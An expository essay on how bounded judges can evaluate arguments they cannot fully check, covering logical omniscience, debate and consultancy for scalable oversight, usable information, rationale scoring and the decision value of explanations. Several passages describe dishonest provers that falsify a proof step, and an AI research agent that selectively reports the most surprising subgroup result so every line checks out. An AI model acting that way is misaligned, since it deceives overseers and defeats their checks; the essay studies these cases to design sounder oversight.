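# Explanation and debate for judges who cannot check every consequence of an argument

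## What is a bounded judge, and what can it not check?

A bounded judge is a person or an AI model that has to decide whether an answer is right, but has too little time, computation or skill to work out everything that follows from the information it has. Examples include jurors hearing expert witnesses and engineers who must approve code that an AI system writes faster than they can read it. Researchers in explanation and debate study how a stronger party can give such a judge good grounds to accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

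Most readers cannot say offhand whether 8,051 is prime, meaning that only 1 and itself divide it exactly, even though the answer follows from rules they learned at school. Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, recalls meeting the number in a school mathematics contest around 1960, with five minutes for the problem and no pocket calculators. He knew that a number that is not prime must have a divisor, other than 1, no larger than its square root, which here is a little under 90. He could therefore try the candidates one by one, and he expected to finish in time. But he spent a couple of minutes looking for a shortcut he suspected existed, and started dividing too late to solve the problem.

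The shortcut is to write 8,051 as 8,100 − 49, which is 90² − 7². Since a² − b² equals (a − b)(a + b), the number is 83 × 97.

Suppose somebody is asked whether 8,051 is prime and answers only "no". A reader who has not done the division has to trust the speaker. If the answer is "no, it is 83 times 97", the reader can check it in a minute by multiplying the two numbers, even if the speaker is dishonest or guessed. Pomerance makes the same point about factoring methods in general. Because anyone can check a claimed factor, people can use a method without a theorem that it always works.

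Strictly speaking, the longer answer contains no new information, because the factors already followed from arithmetic the reader knew. A measure of information that assumes receivers have already worked out every consequence of what they know assigns zero to both answers.

### Logical omniscience

Philosophers call that idealised property logical omniscience: an agent who has it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) credits the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka with identifying the problem in 1962. Nobody thinks that real people are like this. The property comes in as a by-product of the usual mathematics of knowledge, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* sets out. The standard model represents a person's information by a set of possible worlds, the ways things might be that the person cannot tell apart from the way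 things are. The person knows a statement if it is true in all of those worlds. Now if P is true in all of them, and "P implies Q" is true in all of them, then Q must be true in all of them as well. In symbols, with K for "the person knows that":

K(P → Q) → (K P → K Q)

A truth of arithmetic holds in every possible world, so the model credits everybody, small children included, with knowing the factors of 8,051.

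Counterexamples to this model are easy to find. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that people can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. Listing what a person knows does not fix the model either, because the list would leave out facts the person has never considered but would recognize at once. For example, hardly anyone has considered whether 83,190 is prime, but anyone who is asked sees that it is not.

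Whether someone knows a fact can even depend on how the question is worded. The same paper borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can quickly say whether 43 × 37 = 1,591, since (40 + 3)(40 − 3) is 1,600 − 9. The same people would probably be stuck if asked for the prime factors of 1,591, although the fact at issue is the same. An explanation often works by replacing a hard question like the second with an easy one like the first.

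Logicians have tried to model these limits. In an example from *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Alice does not know whether some number is prime. The modeller represents this by letting her consider two worlds possible, one where the number is prime and one where it is not, although one of them is impossible. A simple test then decides which worlds Alice can rule out. The test might show that 3 is prime but fail to settle whether 2^24,036,583 − 1 is. How bounded Alice is depends on how strong a test the modeller gives her.

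### Three things a judge may lack

A judge may lack facts, the computation to work out their consequences, or the skill to see which consequence matters, and each of these limits has a different remedy.

MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, distinguishes a lack of facts from a lack of reasoning. Thinking harder will not settle whether it will rain tomorrow, because nobody has observed it yet. By contrast, the definition of π fixes the digit at the 10^100th decimal place, and people are uncertain about it only because they have not done the calculation. Even though the digit is fixed, someone who learned only that it was odd could reasonably bet evenly on 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9.

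A judge who lacks facts needs a document, a measurement or a witness, and must then decide whether to believe it, while a judge who lacks computation needs time or a machine. Testing 8,051 for factors takes little computation, because only twenty-four primes lie below its square root and at most twenty-four divisions are needed.

Pomerance failed in the contest because he lacked the skill he needed. He had all the facts and, by his own estimate, enough time. He could have derived any number of useless truths about 8,051, such as that it is odd, that its digits add up to 14, or that it is 51 more than 8,000. Only rewriting it as 8,100 − 49 gives the factors quickly, and he did not see that.

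The line between computation and skill is blurry. A judge with unlimited computation would eventually derive every consequence, including the useful one. But a short hint ("try a difference of squares") can help a judge with five minutes more than another five minutes would. Many real judges lack information, computation and skill at once. A patient reading a specialist's report may not have the scan, may not be able to work out the risks from the report's figures, and may not know which figure to worry about.

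### Finding and checking

A bounded judge can do useful work because checking an answer often takes much less work than finding it. The difference is small for 8,051, where trying the primes in order reaches 83 on the twenty-third attempt and the check is one multiplication of two-digit numbers, but it grows quickly with the size of the number. If a 40-digit number has two 20-digit factors, multiplying them by hand takes 20 × 20 = 400 single-digit products, which is tedious but possible. Finding them by trial division would mean going through candidates up to about 10^20.

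Better factoring methods narrow the gap but don't close it. Pomerance notes that by 1994 his method, the quadratic sieve, had factored a 129-digit number that was estimated in a 1976 magazine column to be safe for 40 quadrillion years. As far as anyone knows, factoring is still hard for both people and conventional computers.

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, describes this difference using two classes of yes-or-no problems, P and NP. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the question's length. NP contains the problems where every "yes" has a short certificate, such as a pair of factors, that a computer can check within the same kind of bound. Most researchers believe that NP is larger, but nobody has proved it.

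A certificate for one answer may not help prove the opposite answer. The number 8,053 is prime, so it has no pair of smaller factors to show, and the simplest proof is a list of twenty-four divisions that each leave a remainder. Faster tests exist, but they rely on number theory that most readers would have to take on trust.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) applies the comparison to supervising AI. People can do some tasks themselves, and can therefore demonstrate them to a machine. They cannot do others, such as a backflip with an oddly shaped robot's body, but can judge the result. There are harder tasks that people can neither do nor judge, because the behaviour is too hard to understand or the answer has a flaw too subtle for them to notice.

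Arguments in ordinary language often belong with these last tasks. A pair of factors is short and complete, and multiplying them exposes any error. An argument for a policy or a scientific conclusion usually has none of these properties. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in the quantitative social sciences. The project involves many decisions with several plausible options each, as well as unwritten requirements. For example, the agent should not calculate hundreds of subgroup statistics and then build its analysis on the most surprising one. An agent that did this could still write a paper in which every number is correct. A reader who checked the paper line by line would find no false statement, because the fault is in what the agent left out.

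### Work that people cannot review in full

AI systems now produce so much serious work that people struggle to check it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, written by an unreleased model. Less than a day later it withdrew three of them for errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* attributes the withdrawals to a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 others. A company representative said about 50% of the results were published without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Experts typically need months or years to review a major result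 in mathematics.

Mathematics is also a favourable case. OpenAI supplied many of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. Mathematicians still have to assess the assumptions and judge whether the result matters.

Software also has some automatic checks, called tests, but companies still rely on people to read the code. The economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied firms whose developers adopted AI tools. TechRadar's *Les agents IA écrivent beaucoup plus de code* reports that the amount of code rose by about 30%, with no statistically significant rise in finished software, and that the average time to review a change rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. These figures suggest that reading has become the slow step, though they do not show that reviewers now miss more errors, since part of the delay may be queueing.

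### Oversight, debate and proof

Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check unaided. Most of these methods use AI to help, but the AI helper may also be wrong or dishonest.

In debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides who is right. In consultancy, a single system argues to the judge for an answer that may be wrong. Researchers compare debate with consultancy to find out whether hearing an opponent helps the judge.

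In such arrangements, theorists call the party that offers an argument or proof the prover, and the weaker party that checks it the verifier. They want the rules to be complete, meaning that a prover with a true claim can defend it successfully, and sound, meaning that the verifier will catch a false claim with at least a stated probability, whatever the prover does. In Li and colleagues' version for debate, an honest debater with a correct claim can always win, and an honest opponent of an incorrect claim can win with overwhelming probability.

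The claim that a whole number above 1 is not prime fully meets both conditions when the prover has to supply two smaller factors whose product is that number. A truthful prover can always supply them, because every such number that is not prime has a pair. If the number is prime, no pair exists, so a judge who multiplies correctly will reject whatever the prover sends.

Now suppose a dishonest prover claims that 8,051 is prime and supports this with a list of twenty-four divisions, each showing a remainder. Only the line for 83 is false. A judge who has time to check six lines, picked at random, has a one in four chance of finding the false one. Checking twelve lines raises the chance to one in two, and only checking all twenty-four guarantees finding it. The procedure is complete, since an honest list for a real prime passes every check, but its soundness is poor for a judge who can check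 only six lines.

An opponent who knows the factors can point to the line for 83, leaving the judge only one division to do. This is the basic appeal of debate for a bounded judge. It depends on the opponent finding the bad line and the judge doing the division correctly. The judge's task is easy when the last step is arithmetic, but much harder when it is a question on which competent people may disagree, such as whether a statistical assumption was reasonable.

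## How can information be measured for someone who has not worked out the consequences?

Information theory measures a message by how much it reduces the receiver's uncertainty. Claude Shannon, who founded the theory in 1948, gave an event of probability p a surprise of log 1/p. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit, and an event that was certain to happen carries none. The entropy H(Y) is the average surprise of an unknown quantity Y. For a receiver who knows X, the average surprise that remains is H(Y | X). Mutual information is the difference:

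I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

This works well for telephone lines and compressed files, but it gives an odd result for proofs.

### Why a proof carries no information

Let Y be the answer to a mathematical question, such as whether 8,051 is prime. Y has only one possible value under the rules of arithmetic, so its entropy is zero and no message can reduce it.

Bayesian probability, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief that people revise as evidence comes in, has the same difficulty. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) apply this law to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, because in logic any statement implies every mathematical truth. A perfect Bayesian must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, before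 doing any calculation. The statistician I. J. Good had recognized the problem by 1950.

Philosophers ran into this problem when they tried to measure the information in a sentence. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap did so by counting the possibilities that the sentence rules out. *A quantitative approach to semantic informativity* (de Araújo, 2014) explains that, on their theory, a tautology (a sentence that is true whatever the facts are) has no information and a contradiction has an infinite amount. An argument is valid exactly when "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion" is a tautology, so no valid argument is informative. Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction. According to *Semantic information and artificial intelligence* (2014), it is called a scandal mainly because people do obtain information by deduction.

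### Surface information and depth information

In 1970, Hintikka proposed his own repair, which distinguishes two quantities for sentences in first-order logic, the standard formal language of "for all" and "there exists". Any such sentence is equivalent to a list of alternative descriptions of the world, each worked out to a certain depth, which is roughly the number of individuals the description relates to one another at once. Some of these descriptions contradict themselves. A reader can spot some contradictions by comparing the parts of a description, but others appear only when someone expands the description to include more individuals.

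Surface information excludes only the descriptions whose contradictions are already visible at the given depth. Depth information excludes every contradictory description, including those nobody has found yet. A deduction that expands the descriptions and removes those newly shown to be contradictory increases surface information but leaves depth information unchanged. Proofs can therefore be informative. No algorithm can compute depth information in general, because none can decide which first-order sentences are valid, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936.

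The repair also leaves out a large class of arguments. Solving a sudoku needs no "for all" or "there exists", only "and", "or" and "not" applied to sentences such as "this cell holds a 4". For such arguments, Hintikka's theory has no deeper layer where a contradiction could be hidden, so a completed grid has no more surface information than the printed clues. Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi objected in 2009 that reasoning with "and", "or" and "not" is already hard. As far as anyone knows, the work can grow exponentially with the number of sentences involved.

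D'Agostino and Floridi instead consider what the reasoner has to suppose. A sudoku player can fill the last empty cell in a row using only information already on the page. In a harder puzzle, she may have to pencil in a 4, follow the consequences until two cells clash, and conclude that the cell does not hold a 4. She supposed that the cell held a 4 without ever having that information. They call such suppositions virtual information.

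Depth-bounded logics classify inferences by how many of these suppositions a reasoner must hold open at once, one inside another. In the hierarchy that *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (2022) describes, a reasoner at depth 0 may use only the information she actually holds. At depth 1 she may make one supposition at a time, at depth 2 she may make a second inside the first, and so on. For any fixed depth, a computer can decide in polynomial time what follows. As the depth increases, the logics approach ordinary logic.

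The same paper gives each depth k its own degrees of belief, B_k, which also approach ordinary probabilities as k grows. At a low depth, B_k(φ or ψ) may differ from B_k(φ) + B_k(ψ) even when φ and ψ cannot both be true. For example, a sudoku player may be certain that a cell holds a 4 or a 7 and still have no grounds for leaning towards either.

Depth accounts for one limit on a judge, since most people lose track after two or three nested suppositions, but it does not account for length. An argument of a thousand steps, each following directly from the ones before, has depth 0, so the logic treats its conclusion as something the judge already has, even though a judge with ten minutes would not reach the end.

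### Logical induction

Another approach keeps numerical probabilities for unproved statements and sets a standard for when they are reasonable. In logical induction, a reasoner gives every statement in a formal language a probability and revises it each day, while a slow theorem prover runs alongside. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner who gives it a probability of 50% must be willing to buy or sell the share for 50 cents. The prices meet the logical induction criterion if no trader whose strategy can be computed in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

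The paper proves that an algorithm can meet this standard by constructing one. Each day, one routine gives a budget to each trader in a growing collection and combines them into one large trader. Another routine then searches for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever way the statements turn out. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1, the combined trader never makes more than a dollar in total. If any single trader in the collection could exploit the prices, the combined one could too, so none of them can.

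If late digits of π are hard to predict, a reasoner whose prices meet the criterion learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that the nth digit is a 7. A calculation showing that the digit is a 7 would then give the reasoner log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information, while a perfect Bayesian would get none. The reasoner also learns to give high probabilities to many provable statements long before the theorem prover proves them.

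These guarantees hold only in the limit, or asymptotically with poor bounds on how long they take to set in. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". They also prove that changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether the criterion holds, so a reasoner could quote nonsense for the first million days and still satisfy it. The criterion therefore gives no guarantee to a judge who has to decide a single case today.

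### Usable information

Computer scientists have taken a more direct approach by specifying what the receiver can do and measuring information relative to that. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) represents the receiver by a set V of allowed predictors. A predictor f takes a message x, or no message (written ∅), and returns a probability f[x](y) for each possible answer y.

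They score each prediction by its log loss, −log f[x](y). A predictor that was certain and right loses nothing. One that gave the true answer a probability of one half loses one bit, and one that gave it 1% loses about 6.6 bits. The receiver's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any allowed predictor can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest expected value of −log f[x](y), over all f in V

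H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity without a message. Usable information, or V-information, is the improvement:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Xu and colleagues require V to satisfy one condition, called optional ignorance. If a receiver could make a forecast after reading some message, she must also be able to make it regardless of the message. This guarantees that usable information is never negative, because a receiver who gains nothing from a message can ignore it. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with a fixed amount of bell-curve noise, it equals a multiple of R², the share of variance that a regression explains.

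Usable information breaks a well-known theorem of Shannon's theory, the data processing inequality. According to the theorem, no amount of computing on X can increase what it tells about Y. For any function t,

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

An unrestricted receiver who can predict Y from t(X) can also predict it from X by computing t first. A receiver restricted to V may be unable to do this, because V may contain a predictor f that works on t(X) without containing the procedure that computes t and then applies f.

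Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encrypted messages. A spy intercepts an enemy's plans, encrypted with a public key she knows. With unlimited computation she could decrypt them, so in Shannon's terms the scrambled text and the plain text give her the same amount of information. If V contains only ordinary methods of reading language, the scrambled text has almost no usable information and the plain text has a great deal, so decryption creates usable information.

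An explanation that only works out consequences creates no new evidence, so it helps a judge who lacks computation but not one who lacks facts. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026), a review of machine learning in physics, makes the same distinction about artificially enlarged data sets. Transforming data can bring out what was implicit in them, given the assumptions built into the transformation, but it cannot replace a measurement that nobody made.

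Usable information also depends on direction, unlike Shannon's mutual information, which is the same both ways. Modern cryptography relies on functions that a computer can evaluate quickly but, as far as anyone knows, cannot reverse quickly. If V contains the fast procedures, the receiver can learn a great deal about the output of such a function from its input, but very little about the input from the output.

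### An example with four bits

Four fair coin tosses can be recorded as bits b₁, b₂, b₃ and b₄, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Their parity Y is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. A receiver who sees all four bits can work out Y, so the list carries 1 bit of Shannon information about Y.

Now suppose the judge may read only one entry of the message before giving a probability. V contains every predictor that looks at one entry or none. Whichever entry the judge reads, the other three are as likely to make the total odd as even. The best forecast is therefore 50%, the same as without the message. The loss is 1 bit in both cases, so the usable information is 0. Reading two or three entries would not help, because the total would still be equally likely to be odd or even.

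The speaker can do the work for the judge by adding running parities. Write a ⊕ b for the parity of two bits, which is 1 when they differ. The running parities are

r₁ = b₁, r₂ = r₁ ⊕ b₂, r₃ = r₂ ⊕ b₃, r₄ = r₃ ⊕ b₄

For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 they are 1, 1, 0, 1. The last one, r₄, equals Y, so the judge can read that entry and predict Y with certainty. The usable information is now 1 bit. Everything the speaker added follows from the four bits, so the Shannon information is still 1 bit.

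The usable information now depends on the speaker's honesty. Suppose the speaker gets the first three running parities right but secretly flips a coin to decide whether to reverse the last. Then r₄ is false half the time, and neither it nor any other single entry gives the judge any information about Y, so the usable information falls back to 0. If r₄ were false only one time in ten, the usable information would be about 0.53 bits.

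| What the speaker sends | Shannon information about Y | Usable by a judge who reads one entry |
|---|---|---|
| The four bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The bits and honest running parities | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The same, with the last parity false one time in ten | 1 bit | about 0.53 bits |
| The same, with the last parity false half the time | 1 bit | 0 bits |

A judge who may read three entries can now test a step such as r₃ = r₂ ⊕ b₃, which involves only three entries. If all four steps are correct, the total must be correct, so at least one step is wrong if the total is false. A judge who tests one step at random therefore has at least a one in four chance of catching a false total, without working out the parity.

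A judge who finds a broken step knows that the argument does not support its conclusion, but not that the total is wrong, because two errors can cancel. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, a speaker might list the running parities as 1, 0, 0, 1. The steps for r₂ and r₃ are both false, but the total is right.

### Scoring written explanations

In the parity example the judge had both the question (the four bits) and an explanation (the running parities). To measure the explanation alone, one needs to subtract what the judge could already do with the question. John Hewitt and colleagues introduced a conditional form of usable information for such purposes in 2021. For a rationale R and a baseline B it is

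I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | R, B)

Compared with the four bits alone, correct running parities give 1 bit of information to a judge who can read only one entry. They give none to a judge who can read all four bits and add them up, because that judge can already work out the answer. How much information an explanation provides therefore depends on who receives it.

*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) applies the conditional form to rationales, the reasons that people or language models write in support of an answer. *RORA* (2024) later built another measure on the same quantity. Earlier measures scored a rationale on whether it helps a model predict the answer, so a rationale could do well by restating the question and the answer together. REV therefore uses such a restatement as its baseline. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator",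 the baseline is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

The researchers trained two copies of a language model, T5 Large, to predict the answer. One copy, g′, saw only the baseline sentence b, while the other, g, saw the rationale r as well. The score for a single case is

REV = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y)

If the rationale raises the probability of the answer from 0.4 to 0.8, the score is one bit. A score of zero means the rationale adds nothing to the restatement, and a negative score means the rationale makes the answer less likely.

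Chen and colleagues compared the scores with human judgment by asking crowdworkers to rate four kinds of rationale for each of 230 questions from a commonsense reasoning data set. The workers rated human-written rationales highest, then those a model wrote after seeing the correct answer, then those a model wrote after choosing its own answer, and last those it wrote before choosing. REV gave the same order, but two earlier measures reversed the last two kinds and also gave high scores to bare restatements. On another data set, known for careless human rationales, machine-written rationales scored higher than human ones (0.41 against 0.24).

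These results suggest that the conditional measure picks up something readers recognize as content, but not whether that content is true. Chen and colleagues scored the reasoning of two large models, GPT-3 and LaMDA, on commonsense questions. GPT-3 answered 77% correctly and LaMDA 59%, but LaMDA's average score was slightly higher, at 0.99 compared with 0.92. For both models, rationales for wrong answers scored about as well as rationales for right ones. This follows from the definition, since the score depends on how well a rationale supports the answer it comes with, whether or not that answer is correct. A judge who used REV to decide which answers to accept would therefore reward fluent support for an answer even when the answer was wrong.

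The scores also depend on using T5 Large as the evaluator. Other models can score the same rationales differently, and none of these models has the same limits as a tired human reader.

### Epiplexity

Usable information measures how much better a receiver can predict after reading a message, but not how much there was to learn. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate the two. Their observer may use only programs that run within a time limit T. Among these, they look for the program P that gives the shortest total description of some data X:

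P* = the program that minimizes |P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to record the data, given the program's predictions. The length of the best program, |P*|, is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure the observer can learn. The remaining term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures everything that looks like noise to that observer.

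Truly random bits have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program ("all strings are equally likely") describes them as well as any program can. A string such as 010101… has little of either. The measure differs most from Shannon's for pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short secret seed into a long string that no fast test can tell from random bits. If such a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines the whole output. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer with limited time and no access to the seed, the output has close to a million bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

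They also measured both quantities by training language models on cellular automata. These are rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and its two neighbours'. Each model saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps. Rule 15 produced simple patterns, which the model learned almost at once. The model could not predict rule 30's output at all, so all of that output counted as noise. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, a sign that there was a lot of structure to learn. The three rules are about equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, yet the amounts of structure and noise differed greatly for the same observer.

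The order in which data is presented also matters. If the record of a chess game gives the moves first, a model can easily work out the final position. When the position came first and the model had to predict the moves, the data contained more noise for the model but also more structure it could learn.

The parity of four bits illustrates both parts of the measure. An observer who can read all the bits needs only a short program that adds them up, and has no uncertainty left. An observer who can read only one bit has no pattern to learn, and each answer takes a full bit to describe. The measure also depends on the number of cases. If the data contain only three, the parity program can save at most three bits, which is less than its own length. The shortest description then treats the answers as coin tosses, even though the observer could have computed them.

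Epiplexity is therefore a better guide to choosing training data than to judging a single argument. Finzi and colleagues note that it does not depend on any particular task, so a message may be full of learnable structure that has no bearing on the judge's question. The paper also proves only that some data have epiplexity that grows with the logarithm of their length, which is very slow, and its experiments rely on neural networks to estimate anything beyond that.

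### Honest averages and the best predictor

Usable information is an average over a fixed distribution of questions and messages. A fixed distribution suits data from nature, but speakers may change their messages to mislead the listener. A later section discusses how speakers choose what to say.

Suppose the one-entry judge has dealt only with an honest speaker and has learned to give the final parity a probability of 99%. The speaker then starts to reverse it half the time. The judge now loses about 3.3 bits per case on average, while a judge who ignores the message and says 50% loses 1 bit, so the message is doing harm. Its usable information is still 0, because the definition compares the best predictor for the new situation with the best predictor without a message, and the best response to this speaker is to ignore the message. Optional ignorance rules out negative values, so the measure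 cannot show that a message has misled someone.

A judge who may read three entries faces a similar problem. If the speaker falsifies only the last running parity, the judge can ignore it and compute Y from r₃ and b₄, which recovers the full bit. But the speaker can instead falsify the first step and carry the error forward consistently. Then r₃ ⊕ b₄ is wrong whenever the speaker lies, and a judge who keeps using it learns nothing about Y. The best allowed predictor for this speaker checks whether r₁ equals b₁, and flips r₄ if it doesn't. The usable information is still 1 bit, but only a judge who already knows which step the speaker falsifies can use it.

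MacFie faces the same issue in scoring beliefs about unproved statements. When statements come from a fixed distribution, the reasoner is betting "against nature", and some ways of assigning probabilities score better on average than others. Under worst-case scoring, the best policy is to answer 50% to everything, unless the reasoner can solve the problem exactly. An average score can overrate a method when there is an opponent, but a worst-case score gives no credit for anything short of a full solution.

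The definition also assumes that the judge has found the best allowed predictor. Finzi and colleagues object that V limits only what the receiver can do when making a prediction, and ignores the resources needed to learn how to make it. These can be large even when the rule is simple. Suppose a learner sees strings of random bits, each labelled with the parity of the bits in a fixed but hidden set of positions, and must find those positions. The rule takes one line to write down, but Ran Raz proved in 2018 that a learner whose memory grows more slowly than the square of the string length needs exponentially many examples to find it. If V contains the right parity rule, usable information is measured as if the learner already knew it. The definition therefore still assumes a milder form of logical omniscience, in which the receiver cannot work out everything but knows the best predictor available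 to it.

Epiplexity addresses part of this problem by counting the length of the program and, when researchers estimate it, by applying a single limit to training and prediction combined. But it is still based on the best program within the limit, and a real judge may not have that program.

### One case at a time

Judges usually decide single cases, but the definitions in this section become trivial for a single mathematical question. If the only question is whether 8,051 is prime, V can include a predictor that always answers "no", and the judge has no uncertainty for an explanation to remove. MacFie makes the general point that a bounded probability has meaning only for a set of questions, because the best output for one question is the truth. To call a factorization informative, one has to treat 8,051 as a draw from a range of numbers, some prime and some not, and the amount of information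 depends on the range.

Averages also take many cases to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in measuring usable information from a sample. Suppose every predictor gives the true answer a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. With 10,000 examples, the part of the bound from random sampling is about half a bit at 90% confidence, and another part grows with the variety of predictors in V. With a million examples, the sampling part falls to about 0.05 bits. The bound is a guarantee for bad cases, and actual errors are often smaller. But half a bit is a lot when a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and few kinds of dispute have 10,000 comparable cases with known right answers.

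REV gives a score for a single case, but its evaluators learned from a whole data set, so the score describes how informative the rationale would be to a reader trained on similar examples. The score can be high even when the rationale is false.

### A measure of understanding

Cope and McBurney (2021), in *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness*, measure the listener's understanding instead of the listener's predictions. For a listener X and a phenomenon p, they define understanding as a product:

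κ(X, p) = κ̂ · c · φ · Υ_p · I(z_X; p) / K(p)

The first factor, κ̂, is 1 if the listener reports "I understand" and 0 otherwise. The factor c measures how compactly the listener stores what is relevant to p, and φ measures how connected that information is to other things the listener knows. Υ_p is the listener's performance on tests that require knowledge of p. The final fraction is the share of the information in p that the listener's internal state, z_X, contains. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object.

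The effectiveness of an explanation is the listener's understanding afterwards minus their understanding before. Unlike usable information, it can be negative, which happens when an explanation leaves someone more confused. The understanding score is a product of several factors, so it is zero if any one of them is zero. For example, a listener who has grasped everything but modestly says "I don't understand" scores 0.

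The tests cause the greatest trouble for a theory of bounded judges. Cope and McBurney decide which tests are fair using AIXI, an imaginary agent with unlimited computation that draws perfect inferences from its observations and always chooses the best action. A test is fair if AIXI gets full marks when given both p and the listener's background knowledge, but no marks when given only one of them. This makes sense if p is a fact about the world that the listener has not observed, but not if p already follows from the background knowledge. For example, AIXI could derive the factors of 8,051 from the rules of arithmetic and pass a test on them without any explanation, so the test would not count as fair. If no test on the factors is fair, Υ_p is 0, and by this measure a reader who has just learned them has gained no understanding.

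Cope and McBurney acknowledge that nobody can compute K or AIXI, and that their choice of fair tests needs more study. Their speaker and listener always cooperate. Cope and McBurney leave listeners with limited time or memory, and speakers with motives of their own, to future work.

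## When does an explanation help a limited judge?

A judge usually wants an explanation in order to decide something, such as whether to operate on a patient or accept a proof. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Hullman, Guo and Ustun, 2025) therefore measures the value of an explanation by how much it improves the judge's decisions.

They describe a decision by the actions open to the judge, the possible states of the world, the probabilities of those states, and a score u(a, s) for taking action a in state s. Before choosing, the judge sees some signals V, such as a patient's record, an AI system's prediction and an explanation of it. The best average score anyone could achieve with those signals is

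R_V = the average, over signals v, of the highest expected score available given v

Someone without signals has to choose the same action in every case, and the best score this allows is R_∅. The signals are worth R_V − R_∅ to an ideal decision-maker. Researchers measure an explanation's value to real people with an experiment, subtracting the average score of people without the explanation from the average score of people with it. Unlike usable information, this difference can be negative, because people may follow a misleading explanation.

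### A decision about a biopsy

Hullman and colleagues give the example of a physician deciding whether to perform an invasive biopsy. A biopsy scores 0 if the patient has the disease and −100 if not. Leaving the patient alone scores −10 either way. If the probability of disease is p, a biopsy has an expected score of −100(1 − p), which is better than −10 only when p is above 90%.

Suppose half of all patients have the disease, and each patient has had two blood tests, each equally likely to come back positive or negative. Of patients whose two results differ, 98% have the disease, compared with 2% of those whose results match. A physician with time to read only one result learns nothing from it, so she never performs a biopsy and scores −10. A physician who compares both results performs a biopsy when they differ, for an expected score of −2, and skips it when they match, scoring −10, so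 she averages −6.

An AI system can compare the results for the hurried physician and tell her "the two results differ". If the statement is always true, it is worth 4 points to her but nothing to the physician who has already compared the results.

| What the physician acts on | Average score |
|---|---|
| One result | −10 |
| Both results, compared | −6 |
| One result and a statement that is always true | −6 |
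| One result and a statement that is true 90% of the time, which she always follows | −10.8 |
| The same statement, which she ignores | −10 |

A statement that is true nine times in ten does not improve the physician's decision here, because it raises the probability of disease only to 88.4%, which is still too low for a biopsy. A physician who trusts it anyway does worse than one who never heard it. The statement still carries usable information, because it greatly improves the physician's forecast.

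### What different agents can gain

Hullman and colleagues prove that an ideal agent gains nothing from an explanation that an AI computes from the case and its own prediction, since she could compute the explanation herself. The proof assumes that the AI has no information the agent lacks, such as another scan.

Explanations of this kind can therefore help only people who fall short of the ideal. The paper describes some ways people may fall short.

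A misinformed agent misjudges what the evidence implies. For example, a physician may compare the results but think that differing results mean only an 80% chance of disease, so she never performs a biopsy. Showing her earlier patients with the same pattern, nearly all of whom were ill, could correct her estimate.

A "misoptimizing" agent has the right probabilities but lacks the time or computation to choose well. Suppose a physician knows the probability is 98% but skips a quarter of the biopsies she should do because she is under pressure. This lowers her score by an average of 2 points in those cases. An explanation can help her judge how likely the AI is to be right, so she can follow its advice when her own choice is less reliable.

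An uninformed agent doesn't know how the signals relate to the truth. She doesn't know that differing results suggest disease, or whether the AI is usually right. If the AI tells her that the results differ, she has no reason to change her estimate of 50%. A map of the regions of a scan that influenced the AI wouldn't help her either, because she doesn't know which regions should matter. Only a direct statement about the disease, or about the chance that the AI is right, could help, and she would have to take it on trust.

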